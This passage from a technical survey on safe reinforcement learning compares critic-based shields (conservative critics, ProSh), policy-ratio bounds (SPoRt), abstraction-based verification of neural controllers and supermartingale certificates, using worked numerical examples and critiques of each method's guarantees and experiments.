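For a table of values, the minimum has a simple form. Let $\rho(a\mid s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the actions recorded in state $s$, and let $y(s,a)$ be the average target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

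$$
Q(s,a)=y(s,a)+w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho(a\mid s)}-1\right).
$$

The estimate rises for actions the policy now chooses more often than the data did, and falls for the rest. Suppose the data at Start contain "short" and "long" equally often, the current policy takes "short" 80% of the time and always "recovers" at Edge, and $w=0.05$. With exact targets, the result is:

| Action at Start | True risk | Estimate |
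|---|---|---|
| short | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| long | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| average under the policy | 0.085 | 0.103 |

The average has gone up, as intended, but "long" now looks safer than "short", so a threshold of 0.10 allows "long", the more dangerous action, and blocks "short". If the policy matched the data exactly, the extra term would not raise any of the estimates.

The critic filters actions during training. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if $Q(s,a)$ is below a threshold; otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(p-\hat v)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $p$ is the limit on the probability of failure in an episode and $\hat v$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.03$ and no failures in the previous round, an action passes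 only if its estimated risk is below 0.0003. If more than 3% of episodes in that round failed, the threshold is negative. No action can then pass, because estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the agent always takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate.

The main theorem concerns the policy after each update. With high probability,

$$
\text{failure probability}\ \le\ p+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.
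$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in $\hat v$, $\Delta$ is the average overestimate, and $\delta$ limits how much one update may change the policy. The number $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk, at any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

The left side averages over the starting states, and $\Delta$ averages over the states and actions of earlier policies. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the critic's estimate is high enough at each state and action the filter checks. The table above shows how a filter can go wrong without this condition, dominance at every state.

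The average guarantee also gives no useful limit on failures in the experiments unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny. With the experiments' settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. The only general limit the paper gives is $\epsilon_C\le 2$, so the term could be as large as 2,800. $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28 to cancel a term that large, but it is at most 2 because it is the difference between two averages that each lie between −1 and 1.

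Another theorem shows that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of samples if the designer tightens $p$ over time. This bound depends on the number of states, so it doesn't directly apply to the paper's continuous tasks.

The practical results are much better than the theory. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks: two with a vehicle avoiding traps, two with a robot arm pushing a block, and one with a four-legged robot walking without falling. The failure rate during training was up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the task reward was comparable or better. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. In the car task, collecting 1,000 labelled examples beforehand reduced failures further.

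Even with $p=0$ there were "quite a few failures". Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold then. The failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable in this setup because the critic starts with no data and receives only a signal for failure, so it needs examples of failures to learn what causes them.

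### A budget with a learned critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the violation budget to the model-free setting. Its method, ProSh, gives the agent a budget $x$ for the expected discounted cost it may still incur. A backup critic $Q_b$ estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate.

The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action. The shield first raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action. If the average budget is then at most $x$, the shield accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average down to $x$. If even the backup action's budget exceeds $x$, the agent takes the backup action anyway.

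Suppose falling costs 1, there is no discount, and the agent is at Start with a budget of 0.085. It proposes "long" with certainty. An exact critic puts the lowest cost at 0.097 for "long" and 0.079 for "short", so the shield has the agent take "short" with probability

$$
\frac{0.0974-0.085}{0.0974-0.0789}\approx 0.67
$$

and "long" otherwise. If the critic underestimates "long" at 0.080, the proposal passes unchanged. (The paper's description of the implementation takes the smaller of the requested budget and the critic's estimate, where its definition takes the larger. Only the definition matches the proof.)

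The earlier budget-carrying shield made the agent assign a budget to every possible next state, which is impossible when the next states are unknown. In ProSh the agent assigns budgets only to actions, and any surplus above the critic's estimate carries over equally to every next state. For example, an agent that takes "short" with a surplus of 0.02 has that same surplus at both Goal and Edge, though it has no use for it at Goal. Under the earlier shield, the agent could have moved all of it to Edge, where the surplus would have been 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067. This waste doesn't arise in deterministic environments, and the proof that ProSh can reach the best safe reward covers only those environments.

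The safety theorem is more general. If the starting budget $x_0$ is high enough for the critic's estimate of the starting state, then

$$
\text{expected discounted cost}\ \le\ x_0+\frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma},
$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the critic's largest error at any state and action. The slack adds up errors of at most $2\Delta_b$ per step, with later steps discounted. This is a worst-case measure of error, so the theorem avoids the averaging problem in conservative critics. But nobody can measure the largest error over a continuous space from samples, and the slack is very sensitive to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 gives a slack of 2. To keep the slack at 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.00005 everywhere.

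Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the error shrinks to zero, such as storing the values in a table and exploring enough. These conditions don't determine the error at any particular moment in training. A designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but has to guess how large the margin should be.

ProSh's training also doesn't push the critic's cost estimates upwards. ProSh builds on TD3, a learning algorithm that trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates. Using the smaller estimate is cautious for rewards but optimistic for costs, so ProSh uses a blend of the smaller estimate and the average of the two. This reduces the underestimation, but the blend never exceeds the average. If the two estimates are 0.05 and 0.15, the blend lies between 0.05 and 0.10, while a cautious target would be 0.15.

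### From expected cost to the probability of failure

ProSh limits an expected cost, which also limits the probability of failure if each unsafe step costs 1 and costs are not discounted. If the run ends at the first unsafe state, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. If the run continues and can incur the cost again, the expected cost is the average number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. In both cases, an expected cost of 0.05 guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%.

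An expected-cost limit of 1 or more gives no useful bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. An expected cost of 5 could mean that every episode contains five unsafe steps, or that 1% of episodes contain 500 and the rest contain none. Ganai and colleagues object to expected-cost limits because they allow a positive average cost, which is unsuitable for events like collisions that the agent should avoid at every state where it can.

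Discounting weakens the connection further. A failure after $t$ steps adds only $\gamma^t$ to the discounted cost, so a discounted cost of $D$ implies a failure probability within $H$ steps of at most $D/\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $D=0.05$, this bound is about 0.14 over 100 steps. Over 500 steps it is more than 7, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

The ProSh experiments used cost limits of 10 and 5, so they test control of average cost and say little about the probability of failure. They covered six tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with three runs of each method:

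| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Above PPO-Saute, the only other safe method |
| Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Above PPO-Saute, slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
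| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, with some violations | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, above it within one standard deviation | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

FOCOPS, like CPO, builds the cost limit into each policy update, while PPO-Saute adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward accordingly. PPO-Saute was the safest method on the two Goal tasks but got almost no reward there. ProSh gave the best overall compromise, although the ProSh paper classes every method except PPO-Saute, including ProSh, as unsafe on Point Goal.

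### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with a base policy that is already fairly safe, measures how often that policy fails, and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. It does not use a critic.

The measurement only requires running complete episodes. If the base policy fails with probability above $\epsilon$, it gets through $N$ independent episodes without a failure with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^N$. After 299 episodes without a failure, a designer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 1%. With $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, the designer chooses $\epsilon$ so that

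$$
\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}=\beta,
$$

and the bound holds with confidence $1-\beta$. Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 episodes and set $\beta$ to one in ten million. Their bound was 0.009, which corresponds to roughly 45 failures.

The new policy must then satisfy

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \le\ \alpha\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,
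$$

with a fixed ratio $\alpha\ge 1$. The probability of a particular path with $T$ actions is

$$
\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),
$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Changing the policy leaves $\mu$ and $P$ as they were, and each of the $T$ policy terms grows by a factor of at most $\alpha$. No path becomes more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely. Adding up all the paths that contain a failure gives

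$$
\text{failure probability of the new policy}\ \le\ \alpha^T\epsilon .
$$

The transition probabilities cancel out, so nobody needs to know them. With a base bound of 0.009, the result is:

| Episode length $T$ | $\alpha=1.01$ | $\alpha=1.05$ | $\alpha=1.12$ | $\alpha=1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.084 |
| 21 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.097 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

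An entry of 1 means the formula gives 1 or more. To keep the bound at 0.10 in a 1,000-step episode, $\alpha$ could be at most 1.0024, which allows almost no change.

The formula is loose because it treats every action on a dangerous path as if the new policy had made it more likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. In the four-state example, an agent that always chooses between two actions with equal probability has a three-step risk of 0.1015. With $\alpha=1.2$, a new policy may take any action with probability up to 0.6. The formula bounds its risk at 0.175, but the worst such policy has a risk of 0.114.

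A ratio limit also needs a base policy that chooses actions at random. If the base policy never takes a particular action, the new policy can't take it either, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The method therefore works best with a base policy that is both safe and varied, which may be hard to find.

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching a hazard. They kept $\alpha^T$ small by making the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cutting the maximum episode length from 100 to 21. At each step, a program replaced the new policy's proposed action distribution with the closest one that satisfied the ratio limit. They tested two versions of the new policy, one trained to reach the goal while ignoring the hazard and one trained with the limit in place.

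With $\alpha=1.12$, the bound was 0.10 and the average successful episode became 2.1% shorter, from 14.0 steps to 13.7. The bound reached 1 near $\alpha=1.25$. Over that range, a bound computed from 1,000 test episodes of the new policy stayed at about 0.025. At $\alpha=100$, the policy trained under the limit needed 12.0 steps, 14.3% fewer than the base policy, and its test bound was still about 0.025. The policy trained without regard for the hazard needed 11.3 steps but violated the rule far more often.

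The larger gains therefore came at ratios where the theorem gives no guarantee, and the evidence for safety there comes from testing. The $\alpha^T$ bound has the advantage of being available before the new policy has run. It also covers every policy during training with a single confidence level, because each one is compared with the same base policy and the same set of episodes. However, it applies only to complete runs from the usual starting states, so a shield can't use it to judge an action partway through a run.

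### The case for critics

Researchers who use critics argue that the stronger guarantees depend on information that is unavailable in many problems. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that earlier methods assume known dynamics, a safe default controller, a map of the unsafe states or a function that determines whether any state is safe. Their method needs only a signal when a failure occurs. It could therefore be used to train a four-legged walking robot, for which trying each action thousands of times in every state would be impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make a similar case for ProSh, which needs neither a simulator nor an abstraction of the environment.

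This is a good reason to use a critic, but not to treat its output as an upper bound. The experiments show that even an imperfect critic can prevent many failures. SPoRt also works in continuous spaces without a model, and its bound is valid, but only for short episodes and small changes to a policy that is already safe.

The episode-counting argument works for any fixed policy, including one with a critic that filters its actions. If the designer freezes both the policy and the critic after training, 299 new episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the whole system fails in at most 1% of runs, however inaccurate the critic is. Any update to either one requires a new test, and testing after training cannot prevent failures during training.

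## Neural controllers in continuous spaces: bounds from abstraction and certificates

Counting failures in test episodes gives a failure rate averaged over the usual starting states, but doesn't show whether a particular starting state is dangerous. When positions and speeds are continuous, testing states one at a time leaves infinitely many untested.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight track and falls off if its position exceeds 4 metres. Its controller moves it 1 metre right from positions up to 2.5 and 1 metre left from positions beyond that. With probability 0.2, a fault repeats the move. From position 2 the robot gets no further than 4, and from position 3 it moves away from the end, so the risk of falling off in one step is 0 at both. But from 2.2 a repeated move takes it to 4.2, so the risk is 0.2. A designer who tested only positions 2 and 3 would miss this risk between them.

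### When grouping states is safe

An abstraction groups all the continuous states into finitely many regions, which become the states of an ordinary MDP. The maximum probability of reaching an unsafe region in this MDP is a valid upper bound on the real system's probability of reaching an unsafe state if two conditions hold. First, a region must count as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Second, for every real state in a region, the abstraction must contain a choice with the same outcome probabilities, and each real outcome must lie in the region that the abstraction assigns to it.

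In the example, the controller acts differently on either side of 2.5, so the region from 2 to 3 needs two choices:

| Part of the region | Normal move (0.8) | Repeated move (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | 3 to 3.5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |

The region from 4 to 4.5 contains unsafe positions, so it counts as unsafe. The one-step risk is 0.2 for the first choice and 0 for the second. The abstraction doesn't record where in the region the robot is, so the bound for the whole region is the larger risk, 0.2.

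The proof goes one step at a time. Let $x_k(g)$ be the maximum $k$-step risk of region $g$ in the abstraction. For a safe state $s$ in $g$, let $f(w)$ be the probability of outcome $w$, $s_w$ the state it leads to and $g_w$ the region that contains $s_w$. Then

$$
r_k(s)=\sum_w f(w)\,r_{k-1}(s_w)\;\le\;\sum_w f(w)\,x_{k-1}(g_w)\;\le\;x_k(g).
$$

The first inequality follows from the bound for one fewer step. The second holds because $x_k(g)$ is a maximum over choices, and one of those choices matches $s$. With no steps left, the bound holds because every region that contains an unsafe state counts as unsafe.

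### Verifying a trained controller

Bacci and Parker apply this idea to trained neural networks. Their method, MOSAIC, assumes that actuator faults are the only source of randomness. It requires the probability of each fault and an exact model of how the environment responds to each action.

The program first determines where the network chooses each action. For an action $a$, it adds a final layer whose output is negative when the network chooses $a$ and positive when it doesn't. It then computes bounds on this output over a box of states. If the upper bound is negative, the network chooses $a$ everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the test on each half.

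The program computes the bounds by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. When a neuron's input range includes both positive and negative values, the program uses straight lines that enclose both cases. The resulting bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide, which leads to more splitting.

For each resulting box and each possible fault, the program computes a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this until it has covered $k$ steps or reached a box containing an unsafe state. The maximum risk in the resulting MDP bounds the real risk from every starting state. Where the bound is too high, the program splits the starting box and recalculates.

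Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard balancing tasks, with a 20% chance that each action would happen twice:

| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Regions in the abstraction | up to about 160,000 | up to about 75,000 |
| Running time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

The paper plots the bounds. For the pendulum, the bound was exactly zero over part of the starting region, and 50 rounds of splitting enlarged this part. For the cartpole, the bound was close to zero over large parts of the starting region.

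Seven steps is very short, given that training episodes lasted up to 1,000. The abstraction grows quickly because each step has two possible outcomes, one with a fault and one without. Seven steps would produce 128 paths even if the program never had to cut a box, and 16,384 if it had to cut every box in two.

### Controllers that choose at random

Many learned policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. To handle such policies, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, label each transition of the abstraction with a range of probabilities, which makes it an interval MDP. The earlier proof still works because the policy's actual probabilities at any state lie within these ranges. The paper's own proof instead sets every transition probability to its upper limit, which is invalid because those limits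 can add up to more than 1, but the theorem still holds.

Suppose the robot on the track now has no faults, and between positions 2 and 4 it steps right with probability $0.9-0.2x$ and left otherwise. It can fall in one step only from positions beyond 3, where the probability of stepping right is below 0.3. Splitting the region at 3 gives:

| Region | Probability of stepping right | Where that step leads | Bound on one-step risk |
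|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3 to 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 to 4 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 4 to 5 | 0.3 |

The single region combines the highest probability of stepping right, at position 2, with a fall that is possible only beyond position 3, although no real position has both. Splitting the region lowers the bound for the whole stretch from 0.5 to 0.3. Further splitting can't lower it, because the true risk just beyond position 3 is almost 0.3.

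Bacci and Parker split a region whenever the range of probabilities for some action is wider than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.33, their rule would split the region from 2 to 4, where the range is 0.4 wide, but would not split the two halves further. The program samples the policy at 1,000 points and cuts the region by looking for the boundary that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

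The ranges come from an optimisation program that finds the highest and lowest score the network can give each action in a region. The softmax formula then turns scores into probabilities. The upper limit for an action should combine its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others, but the printed formula uses 1 minus each of those lowest scores instead. For two actions with fixed scores of 0 and −2, the first has a probability of 0.88, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.05. If the software contains the same mistake, the reported bounds may be too low.

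The experiments covered a paddle that must keep a ball bouncing, a car that must not run into the one ahead, and a pendulum. Regions could be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. To save time, the program could also merge a new region into a larger one it had already visited. This selection of results shows how much these options matter:

| Task | Steps | Shape | Range limit | Merging | Bound | Minutes |
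|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

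All three car results are for the same controller and starting states. If the bounds are valid, the true risk is at most 0.031, so the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high. A designer who saw only the 0.62 bound might discard a controller that is fairly safe. The horizons were typically the longest the program could handle within three hours.

### A shield for unknown dynamics

Both methods need a model of the environment. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, learn one from sampled transitions. They use Gaussian process regression, which predicts a function's values from examples and estimates each prediction's uncertainty from how similar the new input is to those examples. Their version, deep kernel learning, uses a neural network to transform the inputs before measuring their similarity.

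The program predicts where each action leads from each region, allows for prediction error and noise, and turns the result into an interval MDP. It then builds a shield without using any information about the controller. The controller may pick the worst permitted action every time, so Reed and Lahijanian bound the risk of the worst policy the shield permits.

The algorithm starts with every action permitted and repeatedly updates the highest risk the agent could reach. When an action's risk reaches the threshold, the algorithm removes that action and restarts the calculation. If every action in a state is too risky, it keeps the one that looks safest.

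In the four-state example with a threshold of 0.10, the algorithm first removes "push on" at Edge and keeps "recover" as the safest action. It then removes "long" at Start, because repeatedly taking it gives an agent a risk above 0.10. Only "short" and "recover" remain, with a long-run risk of 0.079. A check based on the minimum risk allowed "long" at the same threshold, so an agent could keep taking "long" until the agent fell.

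The paper proves the result for policies that choose the same action throughout a region, but a neural controller may choose different actions within one. The restriction seems unnecessary because the maximum already covers every permitted action at every state, so the step-by-step argument for abstractions applies here too.

The claim that the shield permits the largest possible set of safe policies is too strong. In the example of Heck and colleagues, where chance sends the agent to Left or Right, gambling in either place has a risk of 1. With a limit of 0.6, the shield blocks both gambles, even though an agent that gambles only at Left fails with probability only 0.5. The algorithm also approaches the long-run risk from below and stops at a tolerance, so, like ordinary value iteration, it can stop too early.

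Another weakness is that the method multiplies the confidence in the learned model into the transition probabilities, as if the model might be wrong at one step and right at the next. But a faulty prediction for a region stays faulty on every visit. A joint confidence level for all regions, separate from the safety threshold, would avoid this.

Reed and Lahijanian tested the shield on a two-dimensional system and on a simulated satellite with six state variables and 35 actions. Building the satellite abstraction took 17 hours, and building the shield from it took less than five minutes. The guarantee covered only the next two steps, with a threshold of 0.05, and held for 59.6% of the regions. When they required safety over unlimited time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere.

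The shielded satellite did much better in simulation than guaranteed. Of 1,000 satellites that chose actions at random for up to ten orbits, all failed without the shield and none failed with it. By the episode-counting argument, this gives 95% confidence that the shielded random policy fails in at most 0.3% of such runs. For that policy, the test is far more informative than the two-step proof, but it doesn't apply to other policies under the same shield.

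### Supermartingale certificates

An abstraction follows the system step by step, so it grows with the horizon. A certificate can cover unlimited time with a single function $V$ that gives every state a number. For a fixed policy and a limit $p$ on the probability of failure, $V$ must meet these conditions:

- $V$ is never negative, and is at most 1 at every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/p$ at every unsafe state.
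- Wherever $V$ is below $1/p$, its average at the next state is no higher than its current value.

In probability theory, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is a supermartingale. The bound on failure comes from a result called the maximal inequality, which has a short proof. Follow $V$ along a run and freeze its value the first time it reaches $1/p$ or more. The expected value $\mathbb E[V_t]$ after $t$ steps still can't rise, so it is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. The frozen runs each contribute at least $1/p$, and the others can't contribute less than 0. Therefore

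$$
1\;\ge\;\mathbb E[V_t]\;\ge\;\frac1p\,\Pr(V\text{ has reached }1/p\text{ by step }t).
$$

Multiplying by $p$ shows that the probability on the right is at most $p$. A run can't enter an unsafe state without $V$ reaching $1/p$, so the probability of failure is also at most $p$. This bound holds for every $t$, and so for unlimited time.

The certificate is an inductive bound on a different scale. If $x(s)$ is the smaller of 1 and $p\,V(s)$, then $x$ equals 1 at unsafe states and its average never rises. In the four-state example, dividing the inductive bound of 0.09 at Start and 0.28 at Edge by 0.09 gives a certificate with $p=0.09$:

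| State | $V$ now | Average $V$ after the safest action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.93 |
| Edge | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 11.11 | 11.11 |

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network to be such a function. Because they want the system to reach a target as well as avoid danger, they require the average value of $V$ to fall by at least a small fixed amount at each step until the system gets there. One program trains the policy and $V$ together, and a second looks for states that break the conditions and adds them to the training data. As with any inductive bound, the method that proposes $V$ can be unreliable as long as the check is sound.

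The check has to cover infinitely many states, so the second program tests a grid of points and demands a margin at each. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change: if a function has a constant of 2, moving its input by 0.01 changes its output by at most 0.02. Let $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ be the constants of the dynamics, the policy and $V$. If every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, then at each grid point the average of $V$ must fall by more than

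$$
\tau\,L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\bigr).
$$

The factor $L_f(L_\pi+1)$ accounts for the change in the next state, and the added 1 for the change in the current state. If all three constants are 2 and $\tau=0.01$, $V$ must fall by more than 0.14 on average at every step. Žikelić and colleagues penalise large constants during training because a smoother network needs fewer grid points.

With a three-hour limit per run, they proved that their policies reach the target safely with probability at least 93.3% on a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% on a pendulum and 90.4% on a collision-avoidance task. The chance of ever hitting an unsafe state before reaching the target is thus at most 6.7%, 7.9% and 9.6%. The pendulum result isn't comparable with Bacci and Parker's 0.057 over six steps, because the disturbances and controllers differ.

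The method did worse when it couldn't change the policy it had to certify. Given briefly trained policies, it found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policies, it succeeded on two, with 96.7% and 80.9%. A failed search doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe, since training may have missed a valid certificate.

### Dimension, smoothness and noise

The number of grid cells or regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. The satellite abstraction took 17 hours with 51,450 regions, equivalent to only about six intervals per variable.

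More recent work handles controllers with more input variables by solving an easier problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a rocket-landing controller responds wrongly to a random input. The network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. This bound covers only a single decision, and a bound for a whole landing would also have to account for how each decision changes the rocket's next state. The satellite and the rocket have the most variables of the examples here, and neither has a guarantee beyond two steps.

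Other successors require the designer to know less. Žikelić and colleagues need to know the noise distribution, but Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, build an interval MDP from samples without knowing it. Their method constructs a new policy that provably reaches a goal with at least a certain probability, rather than verifying an existing neural controller.

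They still require a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics, as does *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) when the system is nonlinear. This constant can't be determined from samples alone, because the function may change more steeply somewhere than the samples show. If the designer chooses too low a value, the bound can fall below the true risk even when every later step of the calculation is correct.

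Unlimited noise also makes a long-run guarantee impossible, because the system will eventually leave any bounded safe region, however good its controller is. Reed and Lahijanian therefore assume that each disturbance has a maximum size. A designer who can't justify that assumption can only get a bound over a fixed number of steps.
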